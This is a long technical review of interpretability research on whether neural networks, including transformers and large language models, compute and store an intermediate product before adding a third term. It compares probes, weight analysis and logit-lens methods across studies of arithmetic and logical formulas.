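The architecture of transformers gives some reason to expect the linear form. Attention moves information between positions through linear maps, and another linear map produces the final scores for the next token. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (Saurez, Lee and Har, 2026) proved that a feature such a map can extract must lie in the same subspace in every context. But the theorem assumes that a linear map can extract the feature, so it doesn't settle whether the product is such a feature.

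In their own experiment, they trained a small transformer with a nonlinear output stage on division modulo 97. The output stage reached about 95% accuracy, while a linear probe on the same activations reached about 20%. The linear probe also succeeded in the runs where training arranged the numbers in a circle.

A linear probe that predicts a number's size can do poorly when a layer stores the number on a circle. If the layer stores a digit d as the point (cos 2πd/10, sin 2πd/10), the best linear formula for d has an R² of only 0.63, because 9 and 0 are neighbours on the circle. A probe with a separate linear score for each of the ten digits can identify all of them, since a straight line can separate any one point from the rest. This may explain why, in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025), a linear probe did poorly at predicting the output that a model was about to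 write, while a logistic probe, which has one linear score per candidate, reached about 92% and a circular probe about 85%. Before concluding that a layer lacks the product p, a researcher should therefore probe for its digits and for periodic functions of it, such as cos(2πp/10).

A nonlinear probe, such as a small network, can detect a product stored in more forms than a linear probe can. But if the layer contains copies of a and b, the probe may learn to multiply them itself. Its success is informative only if the same probe, trained on the same amount of data, fails on the raw inputs. The result is easier to interpret when the nonlinear probe does no better than the linear one. Zhu and colleagues found no clear advantage for probes with 256 hidden units over linear ones, and took this as evidence that the models store number values at least nearly linearly.

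A probe can miss a faint signal. Shalev Merin looked for a digit that language models had merely copied from a word problem to the last token of the prompt. Standard probes tested on new problems read the digit with an accuracy of 0.12 to 0.27, and never above 0.52 even with 45,000 training questions. But when Shalev Merin took ten versions of a problem that differed only in that digit and subtracted their average activations, a probe read it with an average accuracy of 0.79 to 0.88 in three of the models. On bare additions, where only the numbers changed, standard probes read both operands almost perfectly. A probe's failure to find ab is therefore stronger evidence of its absence on bare sums than on word problems. Even then, as *Excess Separability* (2026) emphasises, the failure shows only that the quantity is not linearly decodable at the point the researcher chose.

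### Which readings remain open

The readings below assume independent inputs and a fair number of examples.

| Result of probing for p = ab | Readings that remain open |
|---|---|
| R² no higher than for the raw inputs | The layer may hold only a and b, or hold the product in a form the probe cannot use |
| R² above the raw inputs, but no higher than in the untrained network | The layer combines a and b, but perhaps only as random weights do; later layers may still use the result |
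| High R² on familiar pairs, poor on new ones | The layer labels pairs, or the probe has overfitted |
| R² close to Var(ab)/(Var(ab) + Var(c)), with y readable | The probe may be using the answer alone |
| R² near 1 on new pairs, with y and c also readable | The layer may hold the product, or the answer and c |
| R² near 1 on new pairs, well above the untrained network, with c not readable | The layer holds the product in linear form and training helped put it there; the network may or may not use it |
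| Linear probe fails, nonlinear probe succeeds | The layer holds the product in another form, or the probe multiplies a and b |
| Linear and nonlinear probes both fail | The product may be absent, at another layer or position, or too faint to find with the available data |

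## What have probes found in small networks trained on composed calculations?

Nobody seems to have published a probing study of a small network trained only on ab + c. TabPFN is the one model that researchers have probed on this exact function, and it was given the function as example rows after training on many other datasets. The rest of the evidence comes from small networks trained on related tasks. Several of those studies date from 2016 to 2024, which is old for this field.

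### TabPFN's jump at layer 6

Gupta, Sethi and Kumar inferred that TabPFN works in stages partly because the probe's score for the product ab rises sharply at layer 6. But when they gave the model rows that followed z = αx + βy and probed for the coefficients α and β, the score followed the same pattern, rising sharply at layer 6 and dropping at the last layer. The model infers these coefficients from the example rows, not by multiplying two inputs, so the jump at layer 6 may only mark the depth at which TabPFN puts many kinds of information into linear form.

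*A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports a similar jump in the classification version of the same model, where the average accuracy of probes for a row's class rose from 0.47 at layer 8 to 0.78 at layer 9. *Is One Layer Enough?*, a comparison of six tabular models, found a lot of redundancy between layers and signs that their computations overlap, which is another reason not to match layers with steps of the formula.

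Gupta, Sethi and Kumar also found that probes with more hidden layers scored lower, and took this as evidence that the model encodes ab linearly. This is weak evidence, because a probe with hidden layers can reproduce almost any linear formula. If it scores lower than a linear probe, it has probably overfitted or trained badly.

In the later study of the same formula, Gupta, Kumar and colleagues removed the attention step's output at one block of features at a time. The prediction fell by up to 37% for the block they call a, 39% for b and only 1% for c. If those labels were right, the results would fit a model in which a and b have to interact early and c can be used later. But the labels are doubtful because, according to the paper's appendix, the software turns the three features into seven and the model reads them in groups of three, so no block can hold a alone. If the order is as the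 appendix describes, the third block holds only a fingerprint that the software adds to each row, and the 1% has nothing to do with c.

### Running totals in a recurrent network

Probes can be more informative when they are used to distinguish between two procedures. Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017) used them this way in *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure*, which extends their 2016 workshop paper. Their recurrent networks read expressions such as (5 − ((2 − 3) + 7)) one word at a time and output the value. The most successful of these was a gated recurrent unit, which carried only 15 numbers from each word to the next.

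A program could solve this task in at least two ways. The recursive strategy works out each bracket separately and stores the outer results until it needs them. After reading the 3, it has computed 2 − 3 = −1 and is still storing the 5. The cumulative strategy adds or subtracts each number as soon as it arrives, so at the same point it has computed 5 − 2 + 3 = 6.

Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema calculated the cumulative and recursive values at every word and fitted a linear probe for each to the same hidden states. On 5,000 expressions with nine numbers, the probes' predictions correlated at 0.95 with the cumulative values and 0.52 with the recursive ones. Because the probes shared the same inputs and linear form, the gap between their scores is more informative than either score alone.

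The cumulative strategy does not fit the network perfectly. Expressions like (5 − (2 − (3 − 7))) should be easy for it, because all the brackets close at the end and the program never has to go back to an earlier sign, yet the probes did badly on them. The predicted totals also changed slightly at every word, whereas the program's total changes only at a number. The researchers concluded that the network roughly follows the cumulative strategy.

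Although the task has only plus and minus, it contains a multiplication of sorts. At each number, the cumulative strategy computes

new total = sign × number + old total

where the sign is +1 or −1. This is ab + c with a limited to two values. The sign depends on earlier operators and brackets, so no formula that simply adds up a separate contribution from each word can give the total. The running total is therefore a stronger test than b − c in a fixed expression.

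Linear probes could also read the sign, with an accuracy of 0.98 to 1 on expressions of up to five numbers and 0.93 on those with nine. But the researchers did not probe for the signed number, which is the counterpart of the product, so we don't know whether the network forms it before updating the total.

The same paper includes tree-shaped networks, whose wiring forces them to form an intermediate result for each bracket. Such a network receives the bracket structure along with the expression and reduces each bracket to two numbers before combining it with anything else, so its answer can depend on the bracket's contents only through those numbers. Six of the eight networks of this kind learned to compare the values of two expressions with an accuracy of 0.98 to 0.99. An ordinary network trained on ab + c has no such restriction.

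### An operand in place of a result

Matsumoto, Heinzerling and colleagues (2023), in *Tracing and Manipulating Intermediate Values in Neural Math Problem Solvers*, trained a six-layer transformer on 190,000 expressions with up to five additions and subtractions of whole numbers. Its answers on 10,000 other expressions had an R² of 0.9988. The researchers found the ten main directions along which each layer's activations vary, instead of fitting a probe for each quantity. They then measured how strongly the position along each direction correlated with the quantities in a − (b − c). The position along one direction at layer 3 had a correlation of 0.973 with b.

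The paper counts b among the intermediate values, but b is an operand that the network receives as input. A person doing the calculation would have to work out b − c as an intermediate step. A heat map shows the correlations for other quantities, but the text doesn't report the correlation for b − c. Even a high correlation would prove little, because b − c is a weighted sum of the inputs.

They then moved the activations along the layer-3 direction while the model worked on 617 − (555 − 602), for which it had predicted 664. This changed the prediction to values from about 200 to 1,000. For each prediction, they calculated the value of b that would produce it, such as b = 519 for an output of 700. They then gave the model real expressions with different values of b and compared its activations with the positions implied by the manipulation. The implied and actual positions had a correlation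 of 0.986 and an R² of 0.687.

At layer 4, the best direction still had a correlation of 0.81 with b, but the same check gave an R² of about −10,600. Moving the activations along that direction did not have the same effect as changing b, even though b was fairly easy to read from it.

The check at layer 3 can't by itself distinguish a direction that controls b from one that controls the bracket or the answer. With a fixed at 617 and c at 602, any change in b changes b − c by the same amount and the answer by the opposite amount. The original correlation of 0.973 does favour b, since b and b − c have a correlation of only 0.71 when b and c vary independently over the same range. The experiment is therefore decent evidence for something we already expected, that the network uses one of its inputs.

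### Intermediates that are not sums

A multiplier is harder to probe for when the network has to infer it. In the y = wx task of Kantamneni and colleagues, one way to answer is to compute w = y/x from an earlier pair of x and y. Like a product, this quotient is not a linear function of the inputs. They studied 25 transformers with one to five layers and hidden states of 2 to 32 numbers, and proposed four criteria for deciding whether a network uses w.

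| Criterion | Result for the 25 transformers |
|---|---|
| A probe can predict w from the hidden states | Larger models often encoded w linearly, some models encoded its square, and small ones often encoded neither |
| Better encoding goes with better performance | Generally true across models; in the best ones, encoding and predictions also improved together as more pairs arrived |
| w explains almost all the variance of some hidden state | It often explained a large share |
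| Changing the encoded w changes the output as predicted | This worked in 4 models, worked partly in 5 and failed in 16 |

For the last criterion, they fitted a formula that predicts a hidden state from w and w², and used it to rewrite the state as if w were 0.5. In the models that encoded only the square, the outputs then matched a w of either 0.5 or −0.5, as we would expect if these models use w².

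The 16 failures are harder to interpret. Some models may not use w at all. If an earlier pair is (2, 6) and the new x is 5, the network can compute w = 6/2 = 3 and then 3 × 5 = 15, or it can avoid w by computing 5/2 = 2.5 and then 2.5 × 6 = 15. But a model could also use w in a form that the rewriting formula failed to capture, so a failed intervention doesn't prove that the model doesn't use w.

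The third criterion seems too strict for a layer that represents more than one quantity. In the separated network with standard normal inputs, a linear probe recovers the product perfectly, but p and p² together explain only 12/28 (about 43%) of the total variance of the four units. Two of the units depend only on c, so p explains none of their variance.

Modular arithmetic, which works with remainders, also produces intermediates that are not linear in the inputs. *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing* (2023) describes a transformer that learned two modular arithmetic tasks. The tasks shared one intermediate variable, and each had another of its own. Linear probes found the variables that each task needs, and a causal analysis gave the same result. Nonlinear probes also decoded the variable used only in the other task, which fits the worry that a powerful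 probe may do the calculation itself. The agreement between linear probes and causal tests is encouraging, but the two gave different results in Darade and Thorat's base-conversion transformers.

*Distinct Computations Emerge From Compositional Curricula in In-Context Learning* (2025) kept the function the same and changed the examples given with it. The transformers had to compute b to the power aˣ and take the remainder after division by a prime P. The useful intermediate is the remainder of aˣ after division by P − 1. If a = 3, x = 2, b = 2 and P = 7, then 3² = 9 leaves 3 when divided by 6, and 2³ = 8 leaves 1 when divided by 7. A linear probe could decode the intermediate when the model had a curriculum of simpler subtasks, but less well when it did not. How well a probe can read an intermediate therefore depends on the training examples as well as the function.

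### Products and sums in logical formulas

Logical formulas are the closest match to multiplying and then adding. If x and y are each 0 or 1, "x AND y" equals the product xy. An OR is true when at least one of its parts is true, so it amounts to adding the parts and checking whether the total is at least 1.

Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025), in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, trained networks on formulas that join eight ANDs with ORs. Each AND took two of the 16 input variables, and no two ANDs shared a variable. The networks had one hidden layer of 16 ReLU units and a single output. They were trained on 30,000 random examples, each with two to six true variables and labeled only with whether the whole formula was true.

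They examined the weights rather than the activations. A ReLU unit can compute an AND as ReLU(x + y − 1), which is 1 if both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise. This requires equal positive weights on the two inputs and a negative constant. In the network they show in detail, every unit that pushed the output towards "true" had nearly equal weights on the two members of each pair and a clearly negative constant. They concluded that the first layer computes the ANDs and the second layer the OR.

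Adler and colleagues recovered the formula from the weights by matching each input with the other input whose weights were most similar, ignoring signs. This almost always found all the pairs once a network had seen enough examples to do well on new ones. A probe would have had to beat a high baseline, because a linear formula in the raw inputs already explains two thirds of the variance of an AND when the inputs are independent and equally often 0 and 1.

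No single unit represents one AND. The paired inputs x₃ and x₁₁ both have positive weights on six of the units that favour "true", and one of these six also responds to three other pairs. The network distinguishes paired inputs from unpaired ones by how many of the units favouring "true" have positive weights from both inputs. For x₃ and x₄, which belong to different pairs, only two units do, and another unit, with a negative weight on the output, offsets the resulting weak signal.

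Matching weights are not enough to make each AND readable. In the mixed network for ab + c, the weights on a and b are equal in size in every unit, yet no linear probe can recover ab. Adler and colleagues came closer to reading individual ANDs in another experiment. They trained networks with 128 inputs and 128 hidden units to detect whether a string of zeros and ones contains four ones in a row, which is an OR of many four-way ANDs. From the weights alone, they worked out which units respond to each possible position of the run, then used those units' activations to locate the runs.

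Across 50 trained networks, this decoder identified exactly the right positions for 83% of new inputs, while always answering "none" would have been right about half the time. The training labels were only yes or no, so the networks had kept the positions distinct without being directly rewarded for it. However, the inputs were fairly special, because they normally had six ones, all within a stretch of eight places.

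The network also needs enough hidden units for the ANDs it computes. With 32 inputs and ANDs of four variables each, errors began to build up when the number of ANDs reached the number of hidden units. Adler and colleagues explain this by counting weights. About half the units push the output towards "true", and about half the weights in those units are positive. For 32 units and 32 inputs, that makes 16 × 16 = 256 positive weights. Each AND needs four of them in the same unit, so there is room for 64 groups of four, or two for each of 32 ANDs. They saw no sign that the networks switched to another method past this limit. A network for ab + c has only one product to form, so this limit should not affect it.

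The networks sometimes used a different method from the formula as written. When the task was an AND of ORs, such as (x₁ OR x₂) AND (x₃ OR x₄), the hidden units detected pairs in which both inputs were false, rather than computing the ORs that Adler and colleagues had expected to find in the first layer. Any such pair pushed the output towards "false". This gives the same answers, because the formula is false exactly when at least one pair is entirely false.

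So the first layer was again computing ANDs, this time of negated inputs. A linear probe could not have revealed this, because "x₁ OR x₂" equals 1 minus "(NOT x₁) AND (NOT x₂)". If a linear probe can read one of them from a layer, it can also read the other.

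## When does training lead a network to store products before adding them?

Long multiplication is a good place to look for stored products, because most digits of the answer depend on several products added together. Number the digits from the right, so that 12 has a₀ = 2 and a₁ = 1, and 34 has b₀ = 4 and b₁ = 3. At each position k, the method has three steps:

- Multiply digits and add the products that belong to this position: sₖ is the sum of aᵢbⱼ over all pairs with i + j = k.
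- Add the carry from the position before, which gives the running value vₖ.
- Write the last digit of vₖ as the answer digit yₖ and carry the rest.

For 12 × 34, the steps are:

| Position | Digit products | sₖ | Carry in | Running value | Answer digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 × 4 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| 1 | 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 × 3 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 |

The answer is 408. Position 1 is ab + c for the inputs 2, 3 and 4, except that the 4 is itself a product.

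The two tasks differ in what follows the addition. In long multiplication, the next step keeps only the last digit of the running value. That step is nonlinear, so computing the running value first helps a network. Later steps use the digit products only as part of a sum.

### Learning from steps that disappear

In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with two layers and four attention heads to multiply two four-digit numbers. At first the training text included written steps. For 12 × 34, these would be 48 (12 × 4), 360 (12 × 30) and their total, 408. With each pass through the data, they deleted eight more tokens from the start of the steps, until only the question and answer remained. The model then got all 1,000 test problems right.

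The same network trained on the same 80,800 problems without the steps got less than 1% of answers entirely right, although it got about 81% of individual digits right. Training it for 60 passes instead of 13 did not help, and neither did using 12 layers and eight heads.

For part of its training, the successful model's loss directly rewarded it for writing values such as 48 and 360, so it did not learn from inputs and answers alone. But each of these values is the product of one full number and a single digit of the other, so the loss did not reward the model for writing the product of each pair of digits separately.

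Bai and colleagues fitted a linear probe for the running value at the position where each model was about to write the matching answer digit. They took the activations from the second layer, between its attention step and its multilayer perceptron (MLP). At positions 2 to 6, the probe's average error was much smaller in the successful model than in the failed one.

They did not compare the probes with a linear formula in the raw digits, which would already do fairly well. If all eight digits are independent and evenly spread from 0 to 9, the best linear formula for s₃ has an R² of 0.83, the same as for a single product, and is off by about 13 on average. The comparison between the models is still useful because both receive the same digits.

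They also changed one input digit at a time and measured the effect on the scores for each answer digit. In the successful model, the early input digits affected the middle answer digits, as they should. Some of these effects were missing in the failed model.

The successful model's attention patterns suggest how the digits come together. In the first layer, a head typically attends to one digit from each number. When the model later writes an answer digit, the second layer's heads attend to the positions where the first layer gathered the relevant pairs. For the answer digit y₂, the paper traces these routes, among others:

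| Earlier position | Pairs that the first layer gathers there |
|---|---|
| b₀ | a₂ and b₀ |
| b₂ | a₁ and b₁; a₀ and b₂ |
| y₀ | a₁ and b₀; a₀ and b₁ |

The first two rows supply the three products in s₂, and the third supplies most of what determines the carry. The remaining product, a₀b₀, has only a small effect on y₂, and Bai and colleagues were less sure how the model obtains it.

### A pair, a product or a sum of products

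Bai and colleagues say that the model "caches" the digit products at these earlier positions. In its account of the work, the University of Chicago says that the early layers compute and store the products. The attention patterns show only that a pair of digits reaches a position, not that the model computes or stores their product there.

The paper's own formula for the output of a first-layer head makes the difference clear. Ignoring position information and a small remainder, the output is

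α·A(aᵢ) + (1 − α)·B(bⱼ)

where α is the share of attention on the first digit, and A and B are vectors that each depend on one digit. A sum of this kind can't equal the product for all digits. A head that gathers 2 and 3 therefore passes on the pair, and a linear probe on its output could predict the product no better than one on the raw digits.

Some part of the network probably multiplies before the point where the probe reads the running value, most likely the first layer's MLP, which comes after the heads have gathered the digits. The second attention step mostly adds up the vectors it fetches. If its attention weights don't depend on the digits, it can't supply the nonlinear part of the products, so those vectors must already contain it. An accurate probe for the running value is therefore indirect evidence of earlier multiplication, but it isn't conclusive, because attention weights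 that vary with the digits could do some of the multiplying.

Even this wouldn't mean that the model stores each product. For 12 × 34, the position of y₀ would gather two pairs of digits, 1 with 4 and 2 with 3. Their products, 4 and 6, have the same place value, so the rest of the calculation needs only their sum, 10. The MLP could compute 10 the way the mixed network computes ab + c, with neither 4 nor 6 linearly decodable. The same applies at the position of b₂, where both products belong to s₂. A separate product seems more likely at the position of b₀, where the traced route gathers only one pair.

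Bai and colleagues report no probe for an individual digit product, so their experiments don't show whether the network stores products before adding them. Probes for 4, 6 and 10 at the position of y₀, fitted after the first MLP, would help show whether the network represents a pair, two products or a sum there.

The probes would also need to allow for periodic codes. Bai and colleagues found that six periodic functions of a digit, including a constant, fit the model's final layer with a median R² of 0.99 and the embeddings of the input digits with a median R² of 0.84. Six such functions would explain about 0.56 of the variance of ten random numbers on average, so the fit is strong for the final layer and more modest for the embeddings. Bai and colleagues also report a perfect fit with more frequencies, but that is guaranteed because the larger set has ten functions, as many as there are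 digits.

### Getting past the middle digits

The model trained only on answers first learned the digits y₀, y₁ and y₇, then y₂. It never learned y₃ to y₆, where the sums contain the most products or depend on long chains of carries.

Bai and colleagues rescued the model by adding a second term to its training loss. They attached a linear probe to each of two heads in the second layer and trained the network and the probes together:

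total loss = loss on the answer + λ × mean squared error of the probes for vₖ

Here λ sets the weight of the extra term. With this term, the two-layer model reached 99% accuracy without any written steps. Its attention again gathered pairs of digits at earlier positions, but one head also attended at once to all the digits needed for an answer digit.

The loss trained this model to make the running value readable, but not the separate products, so a readable running value is unsurprising. The experiment does show that a two-layer transformer can carry out the calculation, so the earlier failure was due to training.

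Training without written steps can succeed in other ways. In *Dissecting Multiplication in Transformers*, Qiu, Li and colleagues (2024) started with a one-layer transformer that got no five-digit multiplications right. They made three changes, which worked well only when combined.

| Changes to the one-layer model and its training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| More layers | 1.6% |
| More layers, answer digits written in reverse | 8.7% |
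| More layers, more simple problems | 64.9% |
| All three | 99.9% |

In the simple problems, only one digit of the multiplier could be nonzero. Each sₖ then contains at most one nonzero product, so the answers reveal the digit products, apart from the carries. For ab + c, the equivalent would be to include many examples with c = 0, where the answer is the product. This might make the function easier to learn, but it wouldn't force the network to store the product separately, since the mixed network also gets these examples right.

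Qiu and colleagues also found where the one-layer model failed. With a multiplier such as 30002, the products from the 3 and the 2 overlap at only two places in the answer, positions 4 and 5. The model that wrote its answers in reverse got these two digits right 34% and 43% of the time, and every other digit at least 96% of the time. So it could handle single products but usually failed where it had to add two. Part of the difficulty may be that one layer of squaring units can add two products, as the mixed network would, but can't also take the last digit of the result.

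On problems with a one-digit multiplier, the loss fell first for digit products without carries, then for carries, and last for carries that cause further carries. *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* (2026) similarly reports that transformers learn each answer digit "semi-independently". Both findings are about the order of learning, and a finished network may compute the parts in a different order or all at once.

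The layout of the digits matters too. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) studies a six-layer transformer trained on a million four-digit multiplications, with a space between digits. The space gives the model an extra position to compute at before it writes each digit. To test for the carry, the researchers copy activations from another problem with the same or nearly the same sum of products, sₖ, and count how often the answer digit changes to match the other problem's carry. This test distinguishes the carry from the sum, but not the individual products within the sum from one another.

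Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, argues that multiplication is hard for transformers only because of how researchers lay out the digits and which architecture they use. Wei wrote the numbers in binary and arranged the digit products in a grid. A network with 321 parameters repeatedly updated each cell from its immediate neighbours, moving the products along diagonals and resolving the carries. After training on numbers of 2 to 6 bits, it made no errors on the samples tested, which included numbers of up to 4,096 bits.

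This is an impressive result about addition, but the network never has to multiply. Its starting grid already contains every product aᵢbⱼ, and its training supplies the correct next grid after each step. A transformer given the same grids learned the single steps perfectly but failed when it had to repeat them on numbers longer than those in training. The experiment supports Wei's point about layout, but it doesn't show whether a network would form the products itself.

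### Asking a model for the partial products

In *Language Models are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned two language models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, on two-digit multiplication without written steps. To test for partial products, they then asked the models to compute the parts of four multiplication methods as separate questions. The lattice method, for example, splits 12 × 34 into 10 × 30, 10 × 4, 2 × 30 and 2 × 4.

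| Method | Change on the parts after training on whole problems (Gemma, Llama) | Change on whole problems after training on the parts (Gemma, Llama) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +4.1, +40.6 points | −6.1, −3.7 points |
| Lattice | +6.8, +40.8 | −10.7, −0.2 |
| Egyptian (repeated doubling) | +3.6, +29.6 | −9.6, −2.7 |
| Repeated addition | −29.0, −59.0 | −20.3, −0.9 |

Deng and colleagues concluded that the models do not calculate with partial products. They argued that a model would probably use one method, so it is odd for three methods to improve together. They also argued that if the models did use partial products, practising them should have helped with whole problems.

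The second argument is stronger, but neither is decisive. The questions test what a model can answer, which may differ from what its middle layers contain. A model might compute 2 × 4 while working on 12 × 34 and still do badly when asked "2 × 4" separately. Fine-tuning on one kind of question can also harm performance on another for unrelated reasons. Some of the improvement may come simply from practice, since two-digit multiplication includes problems such as 10 × 30.

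Their alternative explanation is that models first learn the parts of the answer they can predict from a few input digits. The last digit of 27 × 38 depends only on the 7 and the 8, and the leading digits of the inputs largely determine the first digit of the answer. On problems with three to five digits, accuracy was above 95% at both ends of the answer and fell to about 10% in the middle. The failed model in Bai and colleagues' study also learned the ends first. But these results mostly show how models fail, and a model that eventually gets the middle digits right may use another method.

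### When the theory predicts an intermediate feature

Some theoretical results give conditions under which training will find an intermediate quantity without help. *Learning Hierarchical Polynomials with Three-Layer Neural Networks* (Wang, Nichani and Lee, 2023) studies targets of the form g(q(x)), where x is a list of d standard normal inputs and q and g are polynomials. The simplest case is a quadratic q.

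Their network first passes the inputs through a wide layer with fixed random weights. A weighted sum of that layer gives a single number, m(x), and a second hidden layer of ReLU units receives only this number. The output is

m(x) + Σ cᵢ ReLU(αᵢm(x) + βᵢ)

Training has two stages. The first adjusts the weighted sum that produces m, while all the cᵢ are zero. Because the first layer uses squaring units, m can only be a quadratic, so this stage finds the best quadratic approximation to the target. The second stage adjusts the cᵢ to fit the difference between the target and that approximation.

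Wang and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, the network learns nearly a multiple of q in the first stage. Suppose the target is q³. If q is a sum of many independent terms, scaled to have variance 1, it is close to standard normal. The multiple of q that best predicts q³ has the coefficient E[q⁴]/E[q²], which is then about 3, so the network learns roughly 3q in the first stage and learns to turn it into q³ in the second. This takes a little more than d² examples, whereas a method with fixed features needs about d⁶.

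They also trained all the weights together, as is usual, on a target in which q was cubic. Once the number of examples grew past about d³, the correlation between m and q approached 1. The network had learned to compute the intermediate quantity even though the loss depended only on the final answer. However, its design helped, because all input to the second hidden layer has to pass through a single number.

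In the theorem, q can be a suitably scaled sum of products, such as x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ + …, which is the same form as sₖ in long multiplication. The network recovers the whole sum because g acts on the sum. The theorem doesn't show that m contains any of the products separately. *Learning Hierarchical Polynomials of Multiple Nonlinear Features with Three-Layer Networks* (2024) extends the theory to targets with several hidden features.

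The theorem doesn't cover the target ab + c, because it requires q to have many terms, all of degree two. But ab + c is quadratic, so the first stage would fit it exactly. This means m would equal ab + c, and the second stage would have nothing left to learn. A linear probe could recover the product ab from the wide random layer even before training, but not from m.

Applying a nonlinear function after the addition would not isolate the product either. For the target (ab + c)³, the best quadratic approximation is 12ab + 6c, which still includes c. It is also not a multiple of ab + c, because with only one product the distribution is too far from normal for the theorem's approximation to hold.

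*Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering* (Dandi, Vilucchio and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general account of when depth helps. It simplifies training to an early phase that starts from very small weights and proceeds layer by layer. Each layer picks out the directions in its input that have the strongest simple correlations with the answer, then passes them through random nonlinear units. Depth helps if this exposes a new simple correlation that the next layer can pick out.

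In the worked model, the target depends on about √d hidden features, each quadratic in the d inputs. It takes a quadratic function of those features and applies a curve to the result. The training procedure learns this target from somewhat more than d^2.5 examples, while a method with fixed features needs at least about d⁴. For 100 inputs, ignoring constant factors, that is 100,000 examples instead of 100 million.

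Wortsman Zurich, Tabanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws from Sequential Feature Recovery*, analysed a similar target in which some hidden features matter more than others. Their algorithm recovers the strongest features first, and a feature with half the strength needs four times as many examples. The target squares each feature before adding, so the features matter individually and not only through their sum. The unequal strengths matter too, because if they were all equal, rotating the features would leave the sum of squares unchanged. This is the same freedom that connects the separated and mixed networks. Their algorithm is a layer-by-layer calculation designed for this kind of target, so ordinary training may behave differently.

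Other theory is less specific about what happens inside the network. Huang, Rosasco and colleagues (2026) proved in *Learning Sparse Compositional Functions with Norm-Constrained Neural Networks* that networks with weights of limited size can efficiently learn functions built from small steps. Their bounds apply to the output error, so a trained network can satisfy them without following those steps. Their measure of weight size, which multiplies the weight sizes of the layers, is the same for the separated and the mixed network.

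The procedure that Dandi and colleagues describe can be worked through for ab + c with standard normal inputs. The first layer looks for two kinds of correlation with the answer, y:

- For single inputs, the average of yc is 1, while the averages of ya and yb are 0. This selects c.
- For pairs of inputs, including squares, the average of yab is 1 and all the others are 0. The directions that capture this correlation are a + b and a − b.

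The separated network is built from these, but the procedure mixes the three selected directions with random weights before applying the nonlinear function, so the resulting units look more like those of the mixed network. A linear probe can still recover ab from the layer if it is wide enough and its nonlinear function has a quadratic part. The same layer also gives c and the answer, so the target doesn't require a further layer that adds c to a stored product.

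## Do language models hold the intermediate result of a two-step calculation?

A pretrained language model learns arithmetic from text and processes tokens instead of quantities. Given "2 × 3 + 4 =", it passes the tokens through its layers once and produces a score for every token in its vocabulary. The answer is correct if "10" gets the highest score, whether or not the model computed 6 along the way. The model may also write "2 × 3 = 6" before adding 4, but that case is different because the 6 is then part of its input.

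A language model writes an answer of several tokens over several passes, as when Gemma4-12B-it writes 52 one digit at a time. Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Readout*, found that this model holds the whole number before it writes the 5. They set the activations of a late layer to those for the answer 52, then changed only a part that the output stage can't read to its value for 57. The model still wrote 5, but in tests of this kind its top choice for the next digit switched to the other number's digit 77.6% of the time. So language models can hold numbers they haven't yet written, at least when those numbers are answers.

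### Reading a middle layer as words

A language model's last step is to multiply the residual stream by a fixed table, the unembedding matrix, to get a score for each token. The logit lens applies the same table to the stream at a middle layer. If "6" ranks first there, the stream already points in the direction that would make the model write 6. Unlike a probe, the lens has no weights fitted to the quantity a researcher is looking for, so it can't learn to compute the product itself. But middle layers may store information in other directions, and then the lens returns noise.

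Another advantage of the lens for ab + c is that it has one fixed direction per token, whereas a linear probe for the answer could add the product and c itself. If the product is 6 and c is 4, a layer can show "6" and "4" without showing "10", so the lens can reveal the product before the sum.

In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) applied the logit lens to tasks of the form g(f(x)), mainly in the three-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. Each prompt gave ten worked examples that left out the middle step, followed by a new input. In one task, the model had to add 100 to a number and double the result, as in 922 → 1022 → 2044. In others, it had to give the Spanish translation of a word's antonym, or the birth year of a film's director. For the lens analysis, they used only examples where the model could do each step separately.

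When the model translated antonyms correctly, the English antonym appeared clearly in the middle layers before the Spanish word did. When the task was to give the birth year of a film's director, the director never appeared, even when the year was right. The arithmetic results were less consistent. Whether an intermediate value was visible depended on the number being added, even between tasks of the same form, such as (x + 10) × 2 and (x + 100) × 2.

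Khandelwal and Pavlick scored each example by the best rank that an intermediate value reached at any layer (1 for first place, 1/2 for second, and so on). In 82% of examples, the score was either below 0.1 or at least 0.5, so the model mostly seemed either to represent an intermediate value or to skip it. They call the first kind of processing compositional and the second direct. Which one it used was only weakly related to accuracy (r² = 0.22 across tasks).

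The strength of the intermediate value's trace had more to do with how the model stores the inputs and outputs. For each task, the researchers looked for a single shift that would move every input's vector to its answer's vector. The better such a shift worked, the weaker the trace of the intermediate value (r² = 0.65). A model may be able to skip the middle step when the same shift leads from every input to its answer, which would explain the correlation. The correlation rests on only 12 tasks, but the average r² over several other models was similar, at 0.66.

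The arithmetic tasks provide little evidence about products. The expression (x + 100) × 2 equals 2x + 200, a weighted sum of the input and a constant, so it is not surprising if the model computes it directly, without first computing x + 100. A better test was to take the remainder of x after division by 20 and then double it, but the model solved fewer than ten suitable examples, so the task was excluded from the analysis.

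### A product and then a sum in one pass

The closest thing to a test of ab + c in a large language model is a single example in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026). Claude Opus 4.5 correctly answered 49 to the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =". After the first step, 4 + 17 = 21, the remaining calculation is ab + c with a = 21, b = 2 and c = 7, so the product ab is 42.

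They used a modified logit lens, the Jacobian lens. Leaving aside some rescaling, the two lenses compute

- logit lens: scores = U · h
- Jacobian lens: scores = U · J · h

where h is the residual stream at some layer and U is the unembedding matrix. J describes how small changes at that layer affect the final layer, now or at later tokens, averaged over about a thousand texts. It corrects for the different directions that middle layers use, without any fitting to the intermediate values.

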